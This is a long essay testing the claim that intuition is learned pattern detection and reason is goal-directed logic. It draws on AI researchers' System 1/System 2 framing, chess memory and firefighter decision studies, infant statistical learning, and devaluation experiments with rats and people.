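# Whether intuition is pattern detection and reason is goal-directed logic, in people and in machines

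## The claim and the terms it uses

Intuition and reason are two ways of reaching a judgement. An intuition comes quickly, without steps the person can report, as when a driver feels that the car ahead is about to pull out. Reasoning reaches a conclusion or a plan through steps, each of which somebody can check, as when the same driver uses a map to work out a route round a closed bridge. The distinction goes back at least to antiquity. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys dates its prominence in research on human thinking to the 1960s.

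People who build or write about artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted the distinction, mostly to describe neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections to fit data. These people commonly claim that human intuition is pattern detection that people learn passively, while reason is logic used to reach a goal. They also claim that neural networks acquired intuition years ago and are now acquiring reason.

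That packs together at least six assertions, each of which can be true or false:

1. Intuition is pattern detection, meaning that a person matches a new case to regularities stored from earlier cases.
2. People acquire those regularities passively, from experience they did not choose or influence and with no reward for acting.
3. Reason is goal-directed: it leads to different behaviour when the value of an outcome changes, or when the link between action and outcome does.
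4. Reason is logic, so its steps follow rules of valid inference.
5. Intuition and reason are separate capacities, and a mind or a machine can have one without the other.
6. A machine with both differs in kind from a machine with one, and does not merely score higher.

Someone can accept one of these without accepting the rest. A chess master may well recognise positions by matching them to stored ones, and Herbert Simon defined intuition as recognition in this sense. But the master may have stored those positions through years of playing to win, which is not a passive process. A detective's reasoning may serve a goal throughout without including any deductively valid step.

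### Who has put forward which part

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argued for combining intuition with logic. His example was AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, then among the world's best players of the board game Go. Tegmark concluded that the intuition of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), combined with the logic of "good old-fashioned AI", can produce unrivalled strategy. The older approach relied on rules that people wrote in advance, whereas in machine learning, as the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* explains, the program learns its rules from data.

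Tegmark, though, also attributes goals to systems that don't reason. According to the reading notes on *Life 3.0* at sive.rs, he defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", and goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effect than by its cause. By the second definition, which is less strict than the one in the list above, a network that picks strong Go moves instantly, without reasoning, already has a goal.

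Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, turned the claim into a research programme. His keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), used two labels from psychology: System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, effortful thinking. His slide puts "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1, next to "intuitive" and "habitual", and "Future DL" under System 2, next to "logical", "planning" and "reasoning". In the abstract, he wrote that past progress had come mostly from learning on a static dataset, which is about as close as any of the sources cited here comes to using the word "passive".

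Bengio and Tegmark disagree about how to add reasoning to machines. Tegmark proposes a hybrid. Bengio did not want to return to hand-written rules, and he rejected the term "hybrid" when an audience member applied it to his proposal, according to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019). Engineers have to specify hand-written rules, which does not scale, and such rules cope badly with uncertainty. He had pointed out a year earlier that the brain reasons even though it is all neural networks. Bengio therefore accepts that there are two kinds of thinking, but not that they need two kinds of machinery. In his slides, he classes trained search, which looks like reasoning, as "also system 1".

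Two short statements from December 2024 brought the claim to a wider public. Hinton (2024), accepting the Nobel Prize in Physics, said in *Banquet speech* that the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning", but gave no argument for this. He also thinks that people reason rather little. Three days later Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, spoke at NeurIPS on receiving an award for a 2014 paper. In CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*, he says that deep learning had been replicating human intuition, that "we've endowed our models with some of that intuition", and that early signs of reasoning were now visible. Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024) focused on his warning that reasoning systems are harder to predict.

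Sutskever gave a reason for expecting networks to have intuition in a 2014 talk. His slides, according to a transcript on the site CSDN, stated that a large ten-layer network can do anything a human being does in a fraction of a second. Biological neurons are slow, so a task that takes a person a tenth of a second leaves time for only a few steps in a row. If artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, someone could copy the person's connections into a ten-layer network and get the same performance. The assumption that they are similar enough is the weak point. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses this sort of theorising as "incredibly simplistic and fanciful". Even if the assumption holds, the argument establishes only that suitable connections exist, not that training on data will find them or that people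 acquired theirs passively.

People outside AI also equate intuition with pattern detection. The review *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists and Selected Allied Health Professionals?* describes work in physiotherapy that links System 1 to pattern recognition and System 2 to hypothetico-deductive reasoning. In hypothetico-deductive reasoning, the clinician forms a hypothesis, works out what an examination should find if it is true, and checks for it.

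### System 1 and System 2

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in *Individual differences in reasoning* (2000), a paper about human rationality. The numbers were more neutral than the many rival pairs that Evans (2008) later tabulated, including automatic and controlled, experiential and rational, heuristic and systematic, and associative and rule-based. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous.

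Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, illustrate the difference between habitual and controlled processing with a drive home from the office. On the familiar road, the driver can talk to a passenger. At a roadblock, the driver has to pay attention, look for new information and perhaps ask the passenger to be quiet. Habitual processing uses many areas of the brain in parallel and can take as little as about 100 milliseconds. Controlled processing is a sequence of thoughts, usually ones the person can put into words, and typically takes seconds.

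The labels are a problem because they have come to imply so much. *Dual Process Theory* lists more than twenty features that one theorist or another has attached to each side, from "unconscious" and "shared with animals" to "sequential" and "uniquely human". Six yes-or-no features allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but only two would occur if the features always went together. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* reports that speed, automaticity, lack of awareness and low effort do not always occur together, a difficulty critics call the alignment problem. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts that "System 1" also lumps many processes together, and that Stanovich himself was among those who switched to "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing.

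Careful recent theories claim much less than the popular version. In the formulation that *Emotion Beyond Bias* targets, Type 1 processes run autonomously without using working memory (the small store that holds what a person is thinking about), while Type 2 processes use working memory and support hypothetical thinking. Neither speed nor emotion is part of the definition.

In AI the labels have shifted further. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines", because they produce text piece by piece and can write out intermediate steps before answering. Seven years earlier, Bengio had classed the deep learning of the time as System 1. Models changed a great deal in between, but so did the criterion. Roitman sorts systems largely by whether they answer in one pass or in many. In a 2021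 talk, summarised in AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021), Bengio described System 2 as what lets people deal with very new situations, beyond anything like their training data. A machine that answers in many steps could still fail in such situations.

### Prediction, reward and search on one drive home

One example is a car that must choose whether to turn left, go straight or turn right at each junction between an office and a house.

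Suppose first that engineers have records of thousands of other people's drives. The network receives a description of a junction as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its connection strengths, or weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each turn, say 0.7 for left, 0.2 for straight on and 0.1 for right. The training program then looks up what the recorded driver did and computes an error, usually

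L = −ln p,

where p is the probability the network gave to the turn the driver took. If the driver went left, L is 0.36; if right, 2.30. Calculus tells the program which way to nudge each weight w to make L smaller, and it replaces w by w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After very many corrections the network's probabilities come close to what drivers do at similar junctions. Language models start out the same way, with the next piece of text in place of the next turn.

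This is passive learning, because the network had no influence over which drives the engineers recorded and got no reward for arriving. Its training error didn't measure how early the car got home, so if most people drive slowly on the ring road, it will too.

In reinforcement learning, the program learns from the car's own trips instead of recorded drivers' trips. Each trip receives a reward R, for instance minus the number of minutes it took. In one simple method, the program replaces each weight w by w + η (R − b) ∂(ln p)/∂w, where p is the probability of the turn the car chose and b is the average reward so far. If the average trip takes 25 minutes, a trip of 20 gives R − b = 5, and every turn on it becomes more likely; a trip of 30 gives −5, and its turns become less likely. Because the car picks turns according to their probabilities, it sometimes takes an unlikely one and can find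 a back street that no recorded driver used. The trained program has the same form as before. It is a policy network, which maps a situation directly to probabilities over actions, without comparing routes at the junction.

Comparing routes is a form of search, which means generating possible continuations, evaluating them and choosing among them before acting. Given a map with travel times, a program can list every sequence of turns, add up the minutes and take the shortest. Three options at each of five junctions make 3⁵ = 243 sequences, which a computer can easily compare, but twenty junctions make about 3.5 billion. If the program follows only the two turns that a trained network rates most likely at each junction, five junctions make 32 sequences instead of 243. A second network can estimate the remaining minutes from any junction, so the program doesn't have to follow each route to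 its end. AlphaGo used networks in roughly these two roles.

Suppose the city now closes a bridge. The searching program finds another route as soon as the closure is on its map. A policy network that learned from rewarded trips, and gets no input about closures, keeps heading for the bridge until enough bad trips have changed its weights.

### Three contrasts in one

According to the popular claim, intuition is fast, learned and free of goals, while reason is slow, worked out afresh each time and directed at a goal. Any one of these three differences can occur without the other two.

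Speed is the easiest feature to separate from the distinction between intuition and reason. A satellite navigator works out a new route in a moment, perhaps before the driver has recalled the usual one, so a fast answer can still be computed afresh. Goyal and Bengio describe language learners who are at first painfully slow to apply the rules they have been given, but who after enough practice use them fluently and may even forget them.

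Goals can shape what a system learns. The reward-trained car gives a stored response in one step, and the response exists because it got the car home sooner. The car still may not count as goal-directed, since it drove on towards the closed bridge. Past rewards can shape behaviour that takes no account of its present outcome, and casual versions of the claim use "goal" for both the past reward and the present outcome.

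Computation can also be logical without being directed at a goal. For example, a program could take a hundred statements and print everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. Every step would be valid and checkable, but most of the output would be useless. Even if the program were told that one conclusion was very valuable, it would print the same list in the same order. Logic and goal-directedness therefore need separate tests.

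### What would count against each part

The best evidence against the idea that intuition is pattern detection would be quick, reliable judgements that are not based on earlier cases. Examples would be an infant's expectation about objects that precedes any relevant experience, or an expert whose snap judgements are as good on completely unfamiliar material as on familiar material. The idea that intuition is learned passively needs a different test, which compares a learner who acts and receives rewards with one who only watches the same events. If the watcher's intuitions turn out consistently worse, exposure alone was not enough.

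The claim that reason is goal-directed would be in doubt if people kept carrying out a reasoned plan after its outcome had lost all value to them. It would also be weakened if a quick habit adjusted at once to such a change, because sensitivity to goals would then not set reason apart. The claim that reason is logic has trouble with inferences that are good but not valid. A driver who sees a row of brake lights and concludes that there has been an accident has reasoned in a way a passenger could check, but the conclusion may be false even though the brake lights were real. If most successful reasoning is like this, "logic" is the wrong word for it, unless the word also covers judgements of probability.

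Researchers dispute whether intuition and reason are separate. Evans and Stanovich (2013) open their paper on two-process theories with quotations from critics, including Magda Osman's objection that the evidence for such theories is consistent with a single system. Varga and Hamburger (2014), in *Beyond type 1 vs. type 2 processing*, likewise report arguments that the two types differ in degree. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which participants judged emotional facial expressions either intuitively or deliberately, and the researchers found common activation and no distinct networks. But the experiment used one task, on which deliberation may add little, and two processes can share brain regions. I find it more telling that, as Goyal and Bengio point out, planning needs fast, unconscious processing to propose candidate solutions from a range far too large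 to examine one by one. If so, reason depends on intuition, though intuition can exist without reason, and the claim that they are separate is at most half right.

A difference in kind is the hardest part of the claim to test, because almost any improvement looks dramatic at some point on a scale. Evidence for it would require tasks that a machine with only trained, one-step responses keeps failing however large it grows and however much data it receives, but can do once it also searches or reasons. Smooth gains that a bigger network could match would count against it. Distilled search, in which engineers train a network to give the results of a search in one step, would also count against it if the network kept all the strength of the search on new problems, because the supposed difference in kind would then only be a difference in when the computing took place.

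## Chess masters, fire commanders and infants: is intuition learned recognition?

Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and founder of AI, gave the most definite version of the idea that intuition is pattern detection. In 1992, he wrote that a cue in the situation reminds the expert of something they already know, and that this knowledge provides the answer. He called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein quote and endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Their agreement is notable because Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein spent his studying people whose intuition works. On their account, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same sort of thing as a small child who sees that an animal is a dog and not a cat.

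The definition covers only skilled intuition, so the popular claim is broader than Simon's. Kahneman and Klein give an example of a quick judgement that doesn't come from skill. People are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at the age of four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They take her position on a scale of early reading and choose the same position on the scale of grades, probably without matching her to other early readers whose grades they know. Their answer is too extreme because early reading predicts grades only weakly. Kahneman and Klein also attribute such errors to how memory works, but to a process other than recognition.

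### What a chess master sees in five seconds

Most of the early evidence for Simon's view came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds, then tried to set up the same position on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage also disappeared,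 so the master did not simply have a better memory.

Chase and Simon proposed that a master remembers a position by seeing familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and holding a label for each in short-term memory. If short-term memory has room for about five labels and a master remembers 20 pieces, the chunks must average about four pieces. Chase and Simon used the players' timing to find where each chunk began. In a companion task, players could glance at the board as often as they liked, and they seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance. Chase and Simon therefore treated a longer pause in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

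An incidental result supports the idea that the master's recall depended on small groups of pieces. In a further test on nine positions, he realised that he knew four of the games. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four positions and 79% in the other five, so knowing the game hardly helped him.

Strong players take about a decade of serious play to build up their store of patterns, which Chase and Simon estimated at 50,000 to 100,000. If many of these patterns are linked in memory to a suitable move, a good move can occur to a master before any calculation. The experiment didn't test this link, because it only measured how well people remembered positions. It also included only one master, who was playing little chess at the time.

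In the 1990s, Simon and Fernand Gobet found that strong players keep a small memory advantage even on random boards. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* likewise reports that experts remember random material from their own field better. This contradicts the textbook version of the chess result but fits the theory fairly well. A random board will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and a player who knows more groups will find more of them. If each group had a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing on a random board, a player who knew 50,000 groups would find an average of one per board, while a player who knew 1,000 would find one in every fifty boards.

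In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. If short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and a chunk has at most five pieces, players should remember at most 35 pieces, which is less than a board and a half. Expert players recalled more, so Gobet and Simon revised the theory. They proposed that chunks grow into templates when they recur often. A template has a fixed core, such as the usual arrangement of pieces after a common opening, and slots for the details that vary. In CHREST, a computer program that implements much of the theory, learning a new chunk takes eight seconds but filling in a slot takes a quarter of a second.

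Some psychologists doubted that memory for positions had much to do with playing well. Dennis Holding argued that chess skill lies mainly in looking ahead. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* replies that Holding's theory lacks key mechanisms that pattern recognition could supply. A player who looks three moves ahead has to judge the resulting position, and can recognise patterns in it as well as in the position on the board. Good search therefore needs recognition, though that doesn't make search itself a kind of recognition.

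### Fire commanders who said they never decided anything

Klein went to fire stations in the 1980s to find out how people make life-and-death decisions under time pressure. Klein (2011) recalls in *Insight* that the first commander he interviewed, a firefighter for 16 years, could not remember ever making a decision. The man said he just followed procedures. When Klein asked to see the manual, he learned that nobody had written the procedures down.

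Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. After each officer recounted an incident from beginning to end, the interviewers went back over it and picked out the moments at which the officer could have done something else. They found 156 such decision points, and the officers estimated that 132 of the decisions took less than a minute. The researchers concluded that in 127 cases the officer had seen the situation as a familiar type and known at once how to respond. Officers deliberately compared options in only 18 cases. Very occasionally a single memory mattered, as when a commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and had the crowd moved back.

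Klein developed what he calls the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. A commander first recognizes the kind of situation, as when smoke at the back of a family house makes them think of a kitchen fire. This brings to mind the cues to watch, the goals that make sense, what to expect next and a usual course of action. The commander then imagines carrying out that action at the scene. If it has a flaw, they try to fix it, and if they can't, they imagine the next most plausible action. They take the first one that seems workable, without ranking it against the others.

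In Klein's best illustration, a woman had jumped from an overpass and landed on the struts of a road sign, where she lay face down and barely conscious while two firefighters held on to her. The standard equipment was a harness that snaps on at the shoulders and thighs. The commander imagined his men lifting her to put it on and realized they might all fall. If they attached it from behind, he thought, her back would sag dangerously as they raised her. After rejecting some other ideas, he thought of a ladder belt, a wide belt that firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders. He pictured the men sliding it under her, buckling it and lifting her on a rope, and he could find nothing wrong. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender and wearing a thin sweater. She slipped through the belt and survived only because another crew had raised a ladder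 from the road below.

Recognition brought the harness to this commander's mind, but the harness was no use. He found the fault by working through, in his mind, a sequence of events that he had presumably never seen, and he later missed a fault using the same method. He was carrying out a small search, generating options and evaluating them one at a time before acting. Kahneman and Klein describe this mental simulation as deliberate and assign it to System 2. Simon could reply that intuition is only the part that brings an option to mind, so the example is compatible with his definition. But it does show that expert decisions involve more than pattern detection.

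One fire described in the interviews, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was beyond anything the local firefighters had experienced. Officers compared or invented options at 12 of the 22 decision points in that fire, against 17 of the 134 in all the other incidents. The difference fits the idea that people reason when they don't recognize a familiar pattern. But the officers at the pumping station also had more time and usually decided in groups, which would encourage discussion even in a familiar kind of fire.

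The study has several weaknesses. It relied on officers' memories of incidents, some more than five years old. The researchers did not formally check whether two people would classify a decision the same way, and they did not assess whether the decisions were correct. Sometimes an officer could not think of an alternative, and the interviewer had to suggest one before the moment could count as a decision. But the interviewers probably did not lead officers to describe their decisions as recognition, because they asked about deliberate comparison first and looked for another description only when they did not find it.

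### When an intuition deserves trust

If intuition is recognition, it can be good only where there is something to recognise. Kahneman and Klein conclude from this that good intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer cues that go with particular outcomes, and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions for at least one task, detecting infection. Illness in babies follows fairly regular patterns, and the nurses see many sick babies and soon learn what became of them. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When researchers took them through particular cases in detail, the nurses identified a range of cues. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs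 of infection in adults.

Picking individual stocks fails the first condition. If public information could reliably predict a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. Practice can't teach stock pickers a regularity that doesn't exist, but it can still make them confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a sound one. The same person may also have good intuitions about one matter and poor ones about another. For example, a financial analyst may be able to judge whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced.

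### Listening, memorising and practising

Simon's definition does not explain how the patterns got into memory. The popular claim is that people learned them passively, and the strongest support for this comes from infants. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) played eight-month-olds two minutes of continuous artificial speech made up of four invented words, including *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order with no pauses between them.

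The only clue was which syllables followed which. The transition probability from syllable X to syllable Y is

P(Y | X) = (number of times Y follows X) / (number of times X occurs).

Suppose each word occurs 45 times and never twice in a row. The syllable *da* follows *bi* all 45 times, so the probability of *da* after *bi* is 45/45 = 1. Any of the three other words can follow *ku*, so *pa* comes next about 15 times, and the probability of *pa* after *ku* is 15/45, or about 0.33. A listener who expects word boundaries where the probability drops will divide the stream in the right places.

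In a later test, the infants listened longer to sequences that straddled a boundary, such as *kupado*, than to the words, which suggests that the words had become familiar. They could have told the two apart by frequency alone, without using transition probabilities, because *bidaku* came up about three times as often as *kupado*. Either way, they learned a regularity without any reward, from sounds they had not chosen and could not influence.

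Adults can do something similar with letters. Reber (1967) asked people to memorise strings that he had generated with a set of rules, called an artificial grammar. He then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed them. They did better than chance, although they couldn't state the grammar. A toy grammar suggests how, if every string is a T, then one or more Xs, then an S. Somebody who has memorised TXS and TXXXS has seen the pairs TX, XX and XS. That is enough to accept TXXXXS and to reject XTXS, which contains the unfamiliar pair XT. They don't need a rule, and trying to formulate one may not help. Language models have also done worse on artificial grammars when they wrote out a chain of thought first.

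Expert intuition looks much less passive. Kahneman and Klein say it takes prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback, and they cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master. They add that motivation and the kind of practice affect how fast people learn. Chase and Simon suggest that masters now see at a glance what they once worked out by slow, conscious deduction. If so, a master's intuition consists partly of the stored results of earlier reasoning, much as distilled search stores the results of a program's calculations.

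Still, feedback differs from a reward for acting, because a person can get feedback without making any decisions. A student nurse who only watched, for example, could later learn which babies had been infected. The evidence on chess masters, nurses and fire commanders shows that experts practise, but none of it compares people who practise with people who only watch. It therefore doesn't show how much of the experts' intuition someone could acquire just by watching.

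Acting can even make intuition worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. A colleague who only recorded his visits would have had a better chance of noticing the real pattern.

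Computer models partially test what exposure alone can do. CHREST learns its chunks by scanning positions from master games, without playing or receiving rewards. It reproduces the memory results quite closely, and its simulated eye moves like a master's, resting on a square for an average of 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters. A related program, CHUMP, also learned which moves had followed which patterns and chose moves by recognition alone, but it played weakly. CHUMP knew only a fraction of what a chess expert knows, so its weak play doesn't rule out learning to play well just by watching. Neither program's training was entirely free of goals, because the masters whose games it used had been trying to win.

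### Dreyfus and the whole board

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accepted that experts see before they calculate, but denied that a computer could see in this way by following rules. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then works through possible moves, which he called "counting out". He argued that the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, since people consider fewer than a hundred positions when they analyse a move.

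Researchers could answer that the player had checked the pieces unconsciously. If unconscious checking is fast and accurate, Dreyfus replied, why does the player stop it on reaching the rook and continue slowly and consciously, instead of waiting for the best move to appear? If it is inadequate, what does the player gain from doing the same thing consciously? He concluded that zeroing in is a different kind of process from checking. Drawing on Michael Polanyi, he suggested that cues from all over the board stay at the edge of awareness and make one area look promising or dangerous. The front of a familiar house similarly looks thicker than a façade because the viewer is dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

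In later work Dreyfus extended this into a general view of expertise. He argued that beginners apply rules that ignore the context, while experts, who have a body, a history and a stake in what happens, respond to the situation as a whole. He objected that chunks are fragments that psychologists have defined without regard to the rest of the board. A position contains several chunks, each may suggest a different move, and Simon had not explained how the player chooses a move.

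Gobet and a colleague later answered with an extended version of template theory. A template can cover most of a board, which would explain why players feel they see it as a whole, but they build it up from smaller groups. Masters' eye movements during the five seconds suggest that they take in the position part by part. CHUMP chose between moves by a kind of vote, which took into account how many of the chunks on the board suggested a move and how often that move had followed them in its training games. The extended theory also links chunks to emotions, so that a pattern can feel threatening before the player knows why. This part is more speculative, and CHREST does not include it.

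The results with random boards are the hardest for Dreyfus to explain. A random position has no overall sense for an expert to grasp, yet masters remember slightly more of it than weaker players do. Chunking theory predicts this small advantage, and it is hard to see why a purely holistic theory would. Template theory also offers an answer to Dreyfus's dilemma. Recognition and calculation can be different processes even if both are mechanical. If so, the player switches between them because each can do something the other can't.

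The reply is much weaker on embodiment. Chess depends on the body less than almost any other skill. Every relevant fact is visible on the board, and a researcher can record a pattern as a list of pieces and their positions. A fire commander responds to heat, sound, smoke and the effect of water, which all change from minute to minute. Nobody has a list of 50,000 fireground patterns, and a model that accounts for chess may leave out much of what Dreyfus had in mind.

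### An explanation or a new name

"Pattern detection" explains an intuition when somebody can say what the pattern is and use it to predict how people will do on a new test. The chess work meets this standard. The theory of chunks specified roughly how large the patterns were and how many a person could hold in mind, and it was precise enough for the experiment with several boards to prove part of it wrong. The infant experiment also meets the standard, because the researchers built the pattern into the sounds.

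The fire study does not establish that intuition is learned recognition. Klein and colleagues classified a decision as a match to a familiar type mainly because the officer reported no alternatives and knew at once what to do. Those are also signs of intuition, so saying that the officer recognised a pattern adds little to saying that the officer had an intuition. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing such matches from "if x, then do y" rules once they let the rules depend on context.

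Their most famous case has the same difficulty. A lieutenant led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was growing very hot and was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. The researchers' explanation, that what he saw did not match his usual pattern for a house fire, is plausible. But if a match explains why officers carry on and a mismatch explains why they stop, the theory fits whatever an officer does, unless somebody specifies the expected heat, sound and effect of water in advance. In the work with nurses, the researchers went further by listing the cues, confirming them with nurses at another hospital and using them to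 train new staff.

New ideas are harder still to explain as recognition. *Understanding intuition* (Dörfler and Ackermann, 2012) distinguishes intuitive judgement, which assesses a situation, from intuitive insight, which produces something new, and notes that experts can go beyond the situations they have already met. Kahneman and Klein hold that creative intuitions also come from finding patterns in memory. Their example is a test in which people look for a word that goes with three others. The answer comes easily for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Few people quickly find the answer for "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone who hears "sky" can tell that it is right. This supports Kahneman and Klein in that the associations must already have been in memory. But people who are equally able to recognise "sky" differ greatly in whether they can produce it, so something besides the stored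 pattern must explain the difference.

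## Rats and two-step choices: how goal-directed behaviour is defined and tested

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers it. Nobody can tell which while the food keeps coming and the rat still likes it, so psychologists change how much the rat wants the food and see whether the pressing changes too.

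### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson did this with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. The rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they ate pellets and were injected with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several rounds, they ate fewer pellets. Control rats also had pellets and became ill, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats.

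The last stage has to take place without food, because if pellets had still arrived, a rat could have learned from new experience that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, it had to combine what it had learned separately about pressing bringing pellets and pellets being bad. The comparison with control rats matters because rats press less anyway when no food comes.

Psychologists call this treatment outcome devaluation. They class an action as goal-directed if the animal does it less after devaluation, and as a habit if it doesn't. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a goal-directed animal must know that the action leads to the outcome and be able to judge the outcome by its own current needs. A companion test changes the link between action and outcome rather than the outcome's value, for example by making a response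 prevent a reward.

Rats do not always adjust their behaviour at once. When Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill only once after they had earned sucrose, the rats kept pressing until they had tasted the sucrose again and found it unpleasant. Adams and Dickinson's rats could taste it again during the repeated pairings of sucrose with illness. In a 2005 paper, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence to get sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single illness, the rats did less of the second action but no less of the first. They cut back on the first only after tasting the sucrose again.

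This is odd, because an animal that pictured the sucrose at the end of the sequence and decided against it should drop both actions. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the action nearest the food depends partly on a Pavlovian process, an automatic reaction to expecting food, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. If they are right, an action can pass the devaluation test without being planned.

### How pressing becomes a habit

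After moderate training, rats press less for food that has lost its value, but after long training they keep pressing for it. Dickinson argued in 1985 that an action becomes a habit when the animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it does and how much it gets, so repetition alone may not be the cause. Early in training, a rat sometimes presses slowly and gets little, then presses faster and gets more. With experience it settles into a steady rate, so it no longer finds out what would happen if it stopped.

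Dickinson's account explains why the reward schedule matters. If a pellet becomes available every ten seconds on average and the next press releases it, a rat gets about six pellets a minute whether it presses 60 times or 120. Such schedules produce habits more readily than schedules that reward a fixed number of presses. Dickinson's account also fits an experiment that the course notes *Keyboard Shortcuts?* describe, in which participants learned two actions that each played a different video clip. Some could choose between the actions during training, while others had only one available at a time, but both groups performed each action equally often. The experimenters then showed them one clip until they were tired of it. Participants who had been free to choose now preferred the action for the other clip, while the rest used both actions equally.

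Brain injuries provide the best evidence that habits and goal-directed actions depend on different parts of the brain. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), review experiments in which researchers damaged the outer upper part of rats' striatum, a structure deep in the brain. These rats learned the task fairly normally but stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. After damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, even moderately trained rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. In rats, at least, each kind of control can therefore survive damage that impairs the other.

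### Five failures with people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that long training also produces habits in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and then could press the keys again. Those who had trained for three days adjusted their key pressing less than those who had trained for one. This was still the only such demonstration when de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to get the same effect.

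In one of the five experiments, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised each response twice, and the other group practised each one 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist in full view of the students. Responses on that side fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% on the other side, and extra practice made no reliable difference. Another experiment used an unpleasant noise instead of shocks, and a third used pictures of coins, some of which lost their value in a pretend stock-market crash.

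The last two attempts copied Tricomi's procedure closely, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses during training and the one-day group 1,897. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten their fill of and more for the other one. The data were about four times as probable if the extra training did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did.

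People do have habits outside the laboratory, so something in these experiments must stop habits from forming or from showing. De Wit and colleagues point out that the training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit. Healthy people may also form the habit but override it when they have nothing else to think about. If people can override habits, someone who fails the test by continuing to press may have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

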